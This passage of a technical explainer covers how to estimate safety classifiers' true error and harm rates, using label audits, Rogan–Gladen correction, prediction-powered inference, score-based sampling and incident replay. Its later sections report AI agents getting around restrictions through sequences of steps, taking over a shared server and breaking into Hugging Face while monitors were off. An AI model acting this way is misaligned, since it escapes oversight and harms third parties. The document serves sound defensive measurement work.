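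Nearly all of the drop in measured recall comes from harmless messages that the labellers marked as harmful. If they had only made the opposite mistake, marking 2% of the harmful messages as harmless, measured recall would be 100% and precision 98%.

### Audits of benchmark labels

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware, a company that makes guard models, describes a review of 1,420 cases in which the company's guard disagreed with a public benchmark. The review concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases (51%) and the guard in 648, with 41 ambiguous. The benchmark's label was wrong in 77% of the guard's apparent misses but only 3% of its apparent false alarms. These figures imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

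After correction, the smaller HaloGuard model's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%. The other published figures suggest a smaller drop. In one of the two review rounds, reviewers checked 74% of the misses, and overturning 77% of those would lower the miss rate only to about 4.3%. Averaging over seven benchmarks or over two rounds might explain the difference.

Prompts that the review relabelled as safe include requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", a joke about men and a plan for world domination, and a question in Spanish about how to stalk someone's Facebook photos. Most people would probably accept the joke, but the Facebook question is more debatable. Astroware called it safe because looking at public photos is legal. Astroware judged every prompt by its own policy, which covers requests for harmful help and not hateful language as such, so some of the 731 "mislabels" may be correct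 under the policy the benchmark was meant to follow.

Suleymanov and colleagues also audited samples of public labels, changing 22 of 150 in BeaverTails (14.7%) and 39 of 270 in ToxicChat (14.4%). The three auditors considered only items that CourtGuard had flagged, and a label changed only if they all agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. They apparently knew its verdict, so anchoring may have raised the number of changes.

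The two audits, which both included ToxicChat, tended to correct labels in opposite directions. HaloGuard's reviewers mostly changed "harmful" to "safe", while the corrections that Suleymanov and colleagues highlight go from "safe" to "unsafe", including one for an answer that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes. Each developer mostly found the kind of labeling mistake that made its own system look wrong, as one would expect from an audit of that system's failures.

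Developers have a good reason to start with failures when they check labels, because label errors are concentrated there. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, found this in benchmarks made up of pictures that models get wrong. Based on human checks, it estimates that about 36% of the labels in one of them, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. Because errors are concentrated in failures, the 51% in HaloGuard's audit is a poor guide to the share of wrong labels in the benchmarks as a whole.

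Auditing only failures, as in FAR.AI's review of its judge, also inflates the corrected accuracy. The bias is worse if the classifier shares the labellers' mistakes, perhaps because it trained on similar labels. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong labels. The classifier is wrong on 100 items, and on 30 of those it makes the same mistake as the labellers. An audit of failures would miss those 30 errors and give a corrected accuracy of 93%, when the true accuracy is 90%.

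| | Apparent failures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 90 | 91% |
| After auditing only the failures | 70 | 93% |
| After auditing everything | 100 | 90% |

The audit of failures finds 20 wrong labels, and correcting them raises the classifier's score. It misses the 30 cases where the label and the classifier are both wrong, because those count as successes. The original figure of 91% was therefore closer to the truth than the corrected one. HaloGuard's report calls its corrected figures conservative because the reviewers didn't get to every failure, but that would be fair only if few of the successes had wrong labels.

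### Getting better labels

The easiest way to improve labels is to write a clearer policy. If the rules don't cover looking up a stranger's photos, two careful annotators will give different answers, and adding a third won't settle what the operator wants. Mo and colleagues gave GuardZoo's annotators definitions and standard examples, then training, a trial round and an exam. The researchers checked the first 200 conversations themselves, sent back poor batches, and then sampled new labels every day.

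In double labelling, two people label each item separately and a third settles the disagreements. In the example with 10,000 messages and a 2% error rate, two labellers with independent mistakes would disagree on about 390 messages. If the third person always gets those right, the only remaining errors are the four or so that both labellers made, and a perfect classifier's measured recall rises from 33% to 96%. But labellers who learned the same misleading rule will share many mistakes. If a quarter of each labeller's mistakes are shared, the remaining error rate is 0.5% and measured recall is only 67%.

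*ATBench* (2026) used this procedure for a benchmark of AI agents' actions, with two reviewers for every record and a third for disputes. The reviewers changed few of the safe/unsafe labels, but they made 165 changes to the finer labels on 129 of the unsafe records. Those labels describe the source of the risk, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. An operator who sets a separate threshold for each category should expect the category labels to be less reliable than the safe/unsafe labels.

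Reviewers should label items without seeing the classifier's verdict or each other's labels. The same applies to the person who settles disputes, since someone who sees two votes and a written argument is judging the argument as well as the item. Blind review takes longer because reviewers can't skim a summary first. A team that doesn't have time to use it for every label should at least use it for the labels it will treat as ground truth.

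Audits also need to include unanimous labels. Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, but they sent only 12,327 of its 32,460 items to people. They accepted the labels on the other 20,133 because three language models from different companies had agreed. Unanimous labels are probably better than average, but the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes nearly all agreed on a wrong answer, and a process that sends only disputes to people will never find such cases. Automated checks can't be relied on to find them either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a pair of automated judges found about two-thirds of the wrong labels in one group of images and almost none in another benchmark.

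Checking a random sample of all the labels gives an unbiased estimate of their error rate, and the sample needn't be large. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tested this on about 300,000 words from news articles, with labels marking the names of people, places and organisations. A typical run needed only 281 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels, which was 1.2%, to within two percentage points. That margin is far too wide for rare harm. If 1% of items are harmful, a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of 91% with 0.1% of the labels wrong, but 33% with 2% wrong.

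It therefore makes sense to recheck the "harmful" labels first. In the example, only 296 of the 10,000 messages are labelled harmful. Rechecking them all would find the 198 wrong labels and bring the perfect classifier's measured recall back to 100%, with about 3% of the work of relabelling everything. The two harmful messages labelled harmless would still be counted as false alarms. They are more of a worry with an ordinary classifier, which may have missed them too. To look for such messages, the team would have to use the rest of its time to check a random sample of those that both the labellers and the classifier had judged harmless.

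## How is a true rate estimated from an imperfect classifier and a few human labels?

If a guard model flags 1% of a service's traffic, the share that is actually harmful could be higher or lower, because some flags are false alarms and some harmful messages pass unflagged. An operator who knows how often the guard makes each mistake can use simple algebra to correct the flag rate for both.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

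Every flag is either a caught harmful message or a false alarm. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*:

flag rate = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Specificity is 1 − *f*, and sensitivity is another name for recall, so the same formula can be written as

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

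Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With a flag rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 99.5%, the prevalence is 0.005/0.825, or 0.61%. Small changes in specificity change that answer a lot:

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.0% | 0% |
| 99.3% | 0.36% |
| 99.5% | 0.61% |
| 99.7% | 0.85% |

Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. Lowering it by ten points, to 73%, raises the estimate only to 0.69%, and raising it to 93% lowers the estimate to 0.54%. At a specificity of 98.9%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, because a guard with that many false alarms should have flagged more than 1% of the traffic even if none of it were harmful. A negative result probably means the operator measured specificity on the wrong kind of messages, or on too few of them.

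The simulations in *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) show the same pattern at nine prevalence levels, from 0.1% to 99.9%. Imperfect specificity accounts for most of the gap between the observed and true rates when the condition is rare, and imperfect sensitivity accounts for most of it when nearly everyone has the condition.

Small errors in specificity affect the corrected estimate much less when harm is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied the correction to a scan for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The scanner flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 hand-checked skills it had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, which gave a corrected prevalence of 26.5%. Changing the specificity by 0.2 points would change that estimate by only about 0.2 points. The same scanner would be useless for measuring a harm that affects 0.6% of skills, because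 its false-alarm rate is nearly ten times that.

### Putting an interval on the estimate

The operator only has estimates of sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that includes the resulting uncertainty. Let *q* be the flag rate among *n* items of traffic, *s* the specificity measured on *m*₀ harmless items, and *r* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ harmful ones. Write *J* for *r* + *s* − 1. The variance of the corrected prevalence is approximately

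[ *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ ] / *J*²

The first term covers chance in the traffic sample, and the other two cover chance in the calibration set. Suppose the operator scored a million messages and has a calibration set of 1,000 harmless messages, of which the guard flagged 5, and 100 harmful ones, of which it flagged 83. The estimate is then 0.61%, with a 95% margin of 0.53 percentage points, and the specificity term makes up about 99% of the variance. With the paper's adjustments for small samples, the interval runs from 0% to about 1.1%. Scoring another billion messages would barely narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity with only five false alarms.

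More of the labels should therefore go to harmless messages. The paper's rule of thumb gives about 17 harmless labels for each harmful one here. That rule assumes the flag rate is close to the true rate, which it isn't in this example, and minimising the variance directly gives about 31 to one. The harmless messages also need to come from the operator's own traffic, since guards raise more false alarms on real users' prompts than on curated ones. The source of the harmful examples, which could be a red-team suite, matters less because an error in sensitivity affects the estimate less.

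The paper also considers whether the operator needs the classifier, since the alternative is to label random messages by hand and count the harmful ones. In this example, hand-labelling 1,100 random messages would give a margin of about 0.46 points, slightly better than using the same number of labels to calibrate the guard. The paper compared seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found that human labels alone would have given lower variance than correcting any of the judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to give the lower variance.

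An operator can reuse a calibration instead of starting a new hand count every month. Once they have measured the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, they only need a new flag rate to estimate the new true rate, as long as neither measure has changed.

In the paper's own tests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes used for calibration, the 95% intervals for six chatbots' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But harm is much rarer in traffic than wins are in chatbot comparisons, and all of these calculations treat the human labels as correct.

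### When the correction breaks down

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how the correction fails, which depends largely on *J*, or Youden's index. *J* is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless items equally often. The formula divides by *J*, so for a judge with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, whose *J* is 0.2, the correction multiplies any error in the flag rate by five. This would be a problem for judges that do little better than chance on jailbroken answers, but not for the guard in the example, which has a *J* of 0.825.

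Reusing one calibration set for several models is a separate danger. It is tempting because a new model then needs no new human labels. But a judge can be better at grading one model than another. If the operator calibrates on model B and applies the result to model A, Fiedler shows that the error in A's estimated rate is

[ *p* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *p*) × (difference in specificity) ] / *J*

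where *p* is A's true rate, each difference is A's value minus B's, and *J* is B's.

Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers 0.5% of the time. A guard catches 83% of the harmful answers from both, but its specificity is 99.5% on the first chatbot and 99.3% on the second, perhaps because the second discusses crime more frankly. The guard flags 0.91% of the first chatbot's answers and 1.11% of the second's. If we correct both rates using the first chatbot's calibration, we get 0.50% and 0.74%. The second chatbot then appears to give harmful answers almost 50% more often than the first, although their true rates are equal.

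The error is worse in Fiedler's real example, where two judges graded the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's calibration set put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction made the error much larger, and a reader could not have detected this from the interval. Calibrating the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

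Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference in *J* between models, with intervals. This would have given plenty of warning for biology. On maths questions, however, the difference in *J* was not clearly above or below zero for either judge, yet shared calibration still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the models were practically tied. Checking the difference also requires labels for every model, which removes much of the labelling that sharing saves.

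This matters for safety leaderboards. FAR.AI had no miss rate for its judge on Claude or GPT, so anyone correcting those models' results would have to use the judge's miss rate on Grok and Gemini.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. The operator draws a random sample of the traffic, has people label it, and measures how far the classifier's flag rate in that sample is from the share that people call harmful. Subtracting this gap from the flag rate in all the traffic gives the estimate:

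prevalence = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in sample − harmful share of sample)

Suppose the guard flags 1.00% of all traffic. In a random sample of 10,000 messages, it flagged 110, while people who labeled the whole sample found 68 harmful. The guard's rate was 0.42 percentage points too high in the sample, so subtracting that from 1.00% gives an estimated true rate of 0.58%. The method works with any classifier, however inaccurate, because the random sample measures its average error directly.

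A bad classifier can still add noise, and then the interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ:

prevalence = harmful share of sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in sample)

Setting λ to 0 leaves the classifier out, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The operator picks the value that minimises the variance. Here that is about 0.5, because about half of the guard's flags are right. The sample had 0.10 percentage points too many flags, so it probably had about 0.05 points too many harmful messages, and the estimate drops from 0.68% to 0.63%.

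Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with yes-or-no labels and a large random sample, no standard estimator has a lower variance than the tuned version. They also proved that Rogan–Gladen always has a higher variance than even the untuned version, unless the classifier is perfect. Their variance formulas give these margins for the guard in the example, with 10,000 random labels and so much traffic that chance in the overall flag rate is negligible:

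| Method | 95% margin on an estimate of 0.61% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.18 points |
| Human labels alone | ±0.15 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±0.15 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.12 points |

The untuned method gains almost nothing here, because the guard makes about as many mistakes as there are harmful messages. Even with the tuned method, 10,000 labels give only about the precision that 17,000 would give without the guard. The methods differed more when Chen and colleagues used language models to predict Chatbot Arena votes, with 41 to 49 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost uninformative. Their simulations didn't go below a prevalence of 10%, so there is little direct evidence about how these intervals behave when a sample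 contains only a few harmful messages.

Rogan–Gladen is a better choice than prediction-powered inference when the labelled items are not a random sample of the traffic. Suppose the operator's gold set is half harmful and half harmless. The guard misses 17% of the harmful half and flags 0.5% of the harmless half, so its flag rate on the set is 8.25 points below the harmful share. Prediction-powered inference would add those 8.25 points to the 1% flag rate on the traffic and estimate prevalence at 9.25%. Rogan–Gladen gives 0.61% whatever the mix in the gold set. For the same reason, it remains valid when prevalence changes after calibration, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirmed in simulations.

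An operator who can label a fresh random sample of the traffic being measured should therefore use the tuned prediction-powered method, and an operator with only an old or deliberately balanced gold set should use Rogan–Gladen. If the guard's error rates have changed since the labelling, perhaps because attackers have found a new trick, either method will give misleading estimates from an old gold set. With fresh labels for each model, the tuned method correctly put Gemma ahead in Fiedler's biology test, but it estimated the lead at 14 points instead of 5.

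### When people review only the flagged items

Most operators have human labels only for flagged messages, rather than for a random sample or a balanced gold set. Medical statisticians call this partial verification, which occurs, for example, when a hospital gives the definitive test only to patients who screened positive.

Suppose moderators review all 10,000 flags from a million messages and confirm 5,000. Precision is 50%. Multiplying the flag rate by precision, the correction that the earlier section used for attack success rates, gives 0.5%, but that counts only the harm the guard caught. Recall could be almost anything, depending on the 990,000 messages nobody read:

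| Harmful share of unflagged messages | Missed messages | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 198 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 4,950 | 50% |

A random sample of the unflagged messages has to be large to help, as in the first section's example. If 0.02% of them are harmful, the chance that 500 random ones include even one harmful message is

1 − 0.9998^500 = 9.5%

So the audit finds no misses more than nine times out of ten. By the 3/*n* rule, a sample of 500 with no misses is compatible with a harmful share as high as 0.6%, or about 5,900 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 46% to 100%. The operator would have to read 15,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

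*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) ran into the same problem with scanners that search records of AI agents' work for violations. The precision of a recall estimate depends only on the number of labelled violations. With 50 of them and a recall of 83%, the margin is about 10 points either way, no matter how many harmless records people have also read. Random sampling is a slow way to find those 50. (Operators can also estimate misses from overlapping incident reports, under different assumptions.)

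### Sampling by score

If a guard's scores rank messages at all well, many of its misses will score just below the threshold rather than being spread evenly over the unflagged traffic. The operator can review a larger share of messages there, as long as every unflagged message has a known, nonzero chance of review. Each harmful message found then counts as one divided by its chance of review, so if people read one in ten messages in some group, each miss they find there counts as ten.

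Here is an invented audit of 500 unflagged messages by a guard with a threshold of 0.9.

| Score | Messages | Reviewed | Chance of review | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2,000 | 200 | 1 in 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 20,000 | 200 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Below 0.1 | 968,000 | 100 | 1 in 9,680 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 990,000 | 500 | | 13 | 220 |

The audit found 13 misses, where a uniform one would probably have found none. Adding the 5,000 confirmed flags to the weighted estimate of 220 misses gives an estimated recall of 5,000/5,220, or 96%. Without the weights, 13 harmful messages in 500 would suggest that 2.6% of the unflagged traffic, or almost 26,000 messages, was harmful. Reviewing only the 500 highest-scoring messages would find even more misses, but we couldn't use them to estimate how many were in the rest of the traffic, because no other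 message could have been picked.

The estimate is weakest in the bottom row. Over many audits the estimates would average out to the right number, but in any single audit a miss in the lowest band adds 9,680 to the estimated total if it is sampled and nothing if it isn't. Even if a sample of 100 contains no misses, the band could hold as many as 29,000. The 96% therefore depends on the assumption that the guard seldom gives harmful messages a very low score, which a new kind of jailbreak might make false. Reading 50,000 messages from the lowest band without finding any harm would lower the upper limit on misses to about 58, but few teams can pay people to read that many.

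### Pinterest's prevalence system

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, had run daily for over a year. The system uses a language model to estimate the share of a day's views that went to content breaking a given policy, so each image counts in proportion to its views.

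Each day the system draws a sample in which an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to

number of views × risk score

The risk scores come from Pinterest's existing safety models. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance of being drawn, and items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. An item with 10,000 views and a score of 0.5 is about 50 times as likely to be drawn as one with 1,000 views and a score of 0.1. The estimate divides each drawn item's views by its chance of being drawn. The views cancel out, so each drawn item is weighted in inverse proportion to its risk score, and a violation with a score of 0.01 has 80 times the weight of one with a score of 0.8.

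Pinterest uses the scores only to choose which items to review, so it can change its enforcement thresholds without distorting the measurement. If the risk models get worse, the main effect is a wider interval. Using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone.

A language model that reads images labels the sampled items, using a policy description reviewed by Pinterest's experts. Before Pinterest starts publishing a measurement, the model has to do well enough on a gold set labelled by those experts, and its prevalence figure has to be close enough to one based on the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, Pinterest keeps rechecking the model on subsamples drawn the same way as the daily sample. This matters because error rates on a convenient set of test images could differ from those on the content people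 see. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's labelling takes about a fifteenth as long as human review, costs less than a tenth as much, and is of comparable quality.

The base-rate problem applies to the labelling model too. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would nearly double the measured figure, so Dobi and colleagues tune the prompt mainly to avoid false alarms. In the invented audit above, a labelling model with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly add about 970 misses in the lowest band, more than four times the estimated total.

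Pinterest leaves the Rogan–Gladen correction off by default and applies it when the labelling model's false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. For a prevalence of 0.1%, the first limit is one false alarm in 10,000 harmless views. Verifying that the model is below that limit is very hard, since even 30,000 harmless items without a single false alarm would only just show it with 95% confidence.

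Every estimate comes with a 95% interval. For a prevalence of 0.1% and an effective sample of 50,000 items, the paper's rule of thumb gives an interval from about 0.07% to 0.13%. The effective sample is smaller than the real one because unequal weights reduce precision. When the correction is off, the interval covers only random sampling error, not the labelling model's mistakes. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

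Dobi and colleagues publish the smallest week-to-week changes they can typically detect, which were 5% to 6.5% of the average level for three policies with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day. These are best-case figures because they assume that errors on different days are unrelated. A steady false-alarm rate wouldn't create a false trend, but an update to the labelling model might. If the update raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 0.01%, a prevalence of 0.1% would appear to rise by 10%, to 0.11%.

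For this reason Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. It has the model relabel the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts, who usually find that the false alarms are borderline content, not innocent pictures. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas, changes in what people post and in how the model labels ambiguous cases move the daily figure more than sampling error does. Labelling more items with the same model doesn't make its labels more accurate.

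## What do incident reports add?

Random samples of unflagged messages seldom include a rare miss. An incident report instead starts with a harm that somebody noticed, and the operator then works back to what the classifier did. Even one report can reveal a gap this way, if somebody kept the classifier's input.

### What the records contain

Rerunning a classifier on an old case requires the exact input. For a guard model, that means the whole conversation, including any hidden instructions from the operator. An action monitor also needs the agent's earlier actions and their results. To find out what went wrong at the time, the operator needs the original score, the threshold, the classifier's version and a record of what happened after any flag.

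| Record | What it usually contains | Enough to rerun a classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal log | Conversations or actions, with times and often scores | Yes, if the operator kept the full input |
| User report | A complaint, sometimes with the conversation | Only if it leads back to the log |
| Appeal | A penalty and the user's objection to it | Only if it leads back to the log |
| Public collection | News summaries or security advisories | Rarely |
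| Legally required report | A date and a short description | Rarely |

Appeals are unusual because they mostly reveal false alarms. A reversal doesn't always mean that the classifier misclassified the content it was given, since OpenAI may consider new information from the user when it reviews a penalty.

The AI Incident Database collects accounts of real-world harm from AI, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically gathers cases from the news. Both are good sources for learning what kinds of harm occur. But a news story might quote three messages from a conversation of several hundred, and a classifier's score for those three could differ a lot from its score for the whole conversation.

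Reports to regulators are also short. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a brief description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Most of the qualifying events involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a company might have nothing to report even if its classifier missed a thousand jailbreaks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies will generally have 15 days to report serious incidents involving those systems, and less for deaths or major disruption. The Act already requires developers of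 the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

### Replaying a case

Suppose an agent deletes a customer database at 14:40. The operator feeds the log to the action monitor one step at a time, showing it only what it could have seen at that step, and records each score.

| Time | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Lists the files in its folder | 0.02 |
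| 14:21 | Searches for passwords outside its folder | 0.55 |
| 14:33 | Logs in as an administrator | 0.93 |
| 14:40 | Deletes the database | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor flags the session seven minutes before the deletion. That is plenty of time for an automatic block but too little for a person who takes half an hour to respond. A threshold of 0.5 would give 19 minutes of warning, but the operator should first check how many ordinary sessions score above 0.5.

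The operator then compares the replay with what happened on the day and sorts the failure:

| What the operator finds | Failure | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| No score | The classifier didn't run on this traffic | Extend its coverage |
| A score below the threshold | The classifier missed the harm | Retrain it or lower the threshold |
| A flag, but the harm went ahead | Nobody acted, or the response was too weak | Change what happens after a flag |
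| Nothing that broke a rule | The policy didn't cover the harm | Rewrite the policy |

This step prevents a lot of wasted work, because lowering the threshold has no effect on traffic that the classifier never processes, and a better classifier helps little if reviewers dismiss its flags. One incident can involve several of these failures.

Finally, the operator adds the case to the tests, along with variants that change the wording, the language or the target. Some variants should be harmless, such as an agent deleting a database because its owner asked it to. Otherwise, retraining may teach the monitor to flag every deletion. All the variants of one incident should go into the same set, either training or test. As with variants of a single attack, 20 versions of one incident may provide little more evidence than one independent test.

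A replay of recorded actions tests the monitor only on what the agent did. If the monitor had blocked the login at 14:33, the agent might have tried something else, and the log can't show whether the monitor would have caught that too.

### OpenAI's long-running model

An operator can overcome this limit by rerunning the agent itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes doing so with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. When staff began using the model, it got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Many existing controls judged one action at a time. In some cases each step looked acceptable, but the whole sequence evaded a restriction.

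OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then restarted the model in a small set of environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts, so we can't calculate a miss rate.

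People have to label what happened in each rerun of an incident before anyone can calculate the monitor's recall, because the model doesn't always misbehave in the same way again. If the model repeats a harmful action in 30 of 100 reruns and the monitor flags 20 of those 30, its recall is 67%. Dividing the 20 flags by all 100 reruns would wrongly give 20%.

Some severity ratings may also be misleading. One of the low-severity misses was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI may have rated it low because the damage would have stayed on that machine. But if the timeout was the reason, the rating reflects luck more than the quality of the monitor. A log should record both what an action did and what it would have done if it had worked.

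OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It published this on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to a break-in at another company. The two are consistent because the break-in happened during evaluations that its monitors of model reasoning didn't cover. A report that no circumvention was observed is therefore informative only about activity that was monitored.

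### The Hugging Face breach

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe at least two of the failures in the table above.

One problem was coverage. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but they didn't run on these evaluations. OpenAI also left out the classifiers that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Since neither the monitors nor the classifiers were running, changing their thresholds could not have helped.

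The other was the response to warnings. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, an ordinary cybersecurity tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to agents in the same kind of evaluation, which were communicating through a shared software server. The responders advised that the run could continue. Another team had noticed similar activity in late May. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that the agents had taken control of the server. They fixed what they had found and evaluations resumed on 7 July, but the people leading the response didn't understand how much the communication between agents mattered.

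OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The real alert in June gave two weeks' notice and didn't prevent the breach, though stopping that run might not have prevented it either, since the agents later used a different vulnerability. OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitors' recall when it reviewed old training runs. If the deployed monitor has the same improvements, OpenAI was testing it on a case it had learned to catch. Without a false-alarm rate, readers can't tell how often the monitor would have paged the team when nothing was wrong.

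Two other replays tested OpenAI's safeguards. In preliminary experiments, its auto-review system, in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says that the cyber classifiers on its public products would have flagged the agents' answers as unsafe. This second result is weaker evidence, because the evaluation asks agents to exploit software, so the classifiers would presumably flag even an agent that did only what it was told.

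OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, responders let the run continue. Under the new rule, false alarms also interrupt research. If the monitor raised 20 false alarms a week and staff could rule out 15 of them in time, they would pause five runs unnecessarily.

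Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company had not told the police.

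O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated classifier detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it because they did not see "credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a referral.

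OpenAI has since loosened that criterion. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and O'Leary writes that OpenAI would now refer the same account. The classifier had already flagged the account, so the operator has to replay the human decision as well as the classifier to see the effect of this change.

Testing a referral rule on one known attacker also doesn't show how the rule would affect everyone else. Suppose a looser rule sends the police 1,000 more accounts a year, two of which belong to people planning an attack. Preventing two attacks may well justify 998 false leads, but an operator can't judge that without knowing roughly how many extra referrals the rule would produce.

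The case raised questions about detection as well as referral. OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed the attacker's second account, which the company found only after her name became public. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, covers a journalist's finding that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its own safeguards. If that is right, some of its answers were probably misses too.

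The reason for the referral decision is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. If the claims are true, the decision depended less on the written criterion than on who had the power to apply it.

### Why reports don't give a rate

Incident reports can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how much harm went unreported. They also overrepresent severe cases, which people are more likely to report.

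Suppose a product causes 1,000 minor harms and 20 severe ones in a year, and users report 1% of the minor harms and 80% of the severe ones. The operator receives 10 reports of minor harm and 16 of severe harm, so severe harms make up 62% of the reports but only 2% of the harms. A classifier retrained on those reports in the same proportions would see a far higher share of severe harms in training than in actual traffic.

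Publicity also affects the count. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A monthly chart of such disclosures would show a jump that summer, but some of the jump may have come from companies checking old logs or feeling more pressure to disclose. If a news story doubles the share of harms that people report, the number of reports doubles even though the product is no more dangerous.

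### Estimating the misses nobody found

An operator can estimate a classifier's total misses from two lists of misses by counting how many appear on both. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

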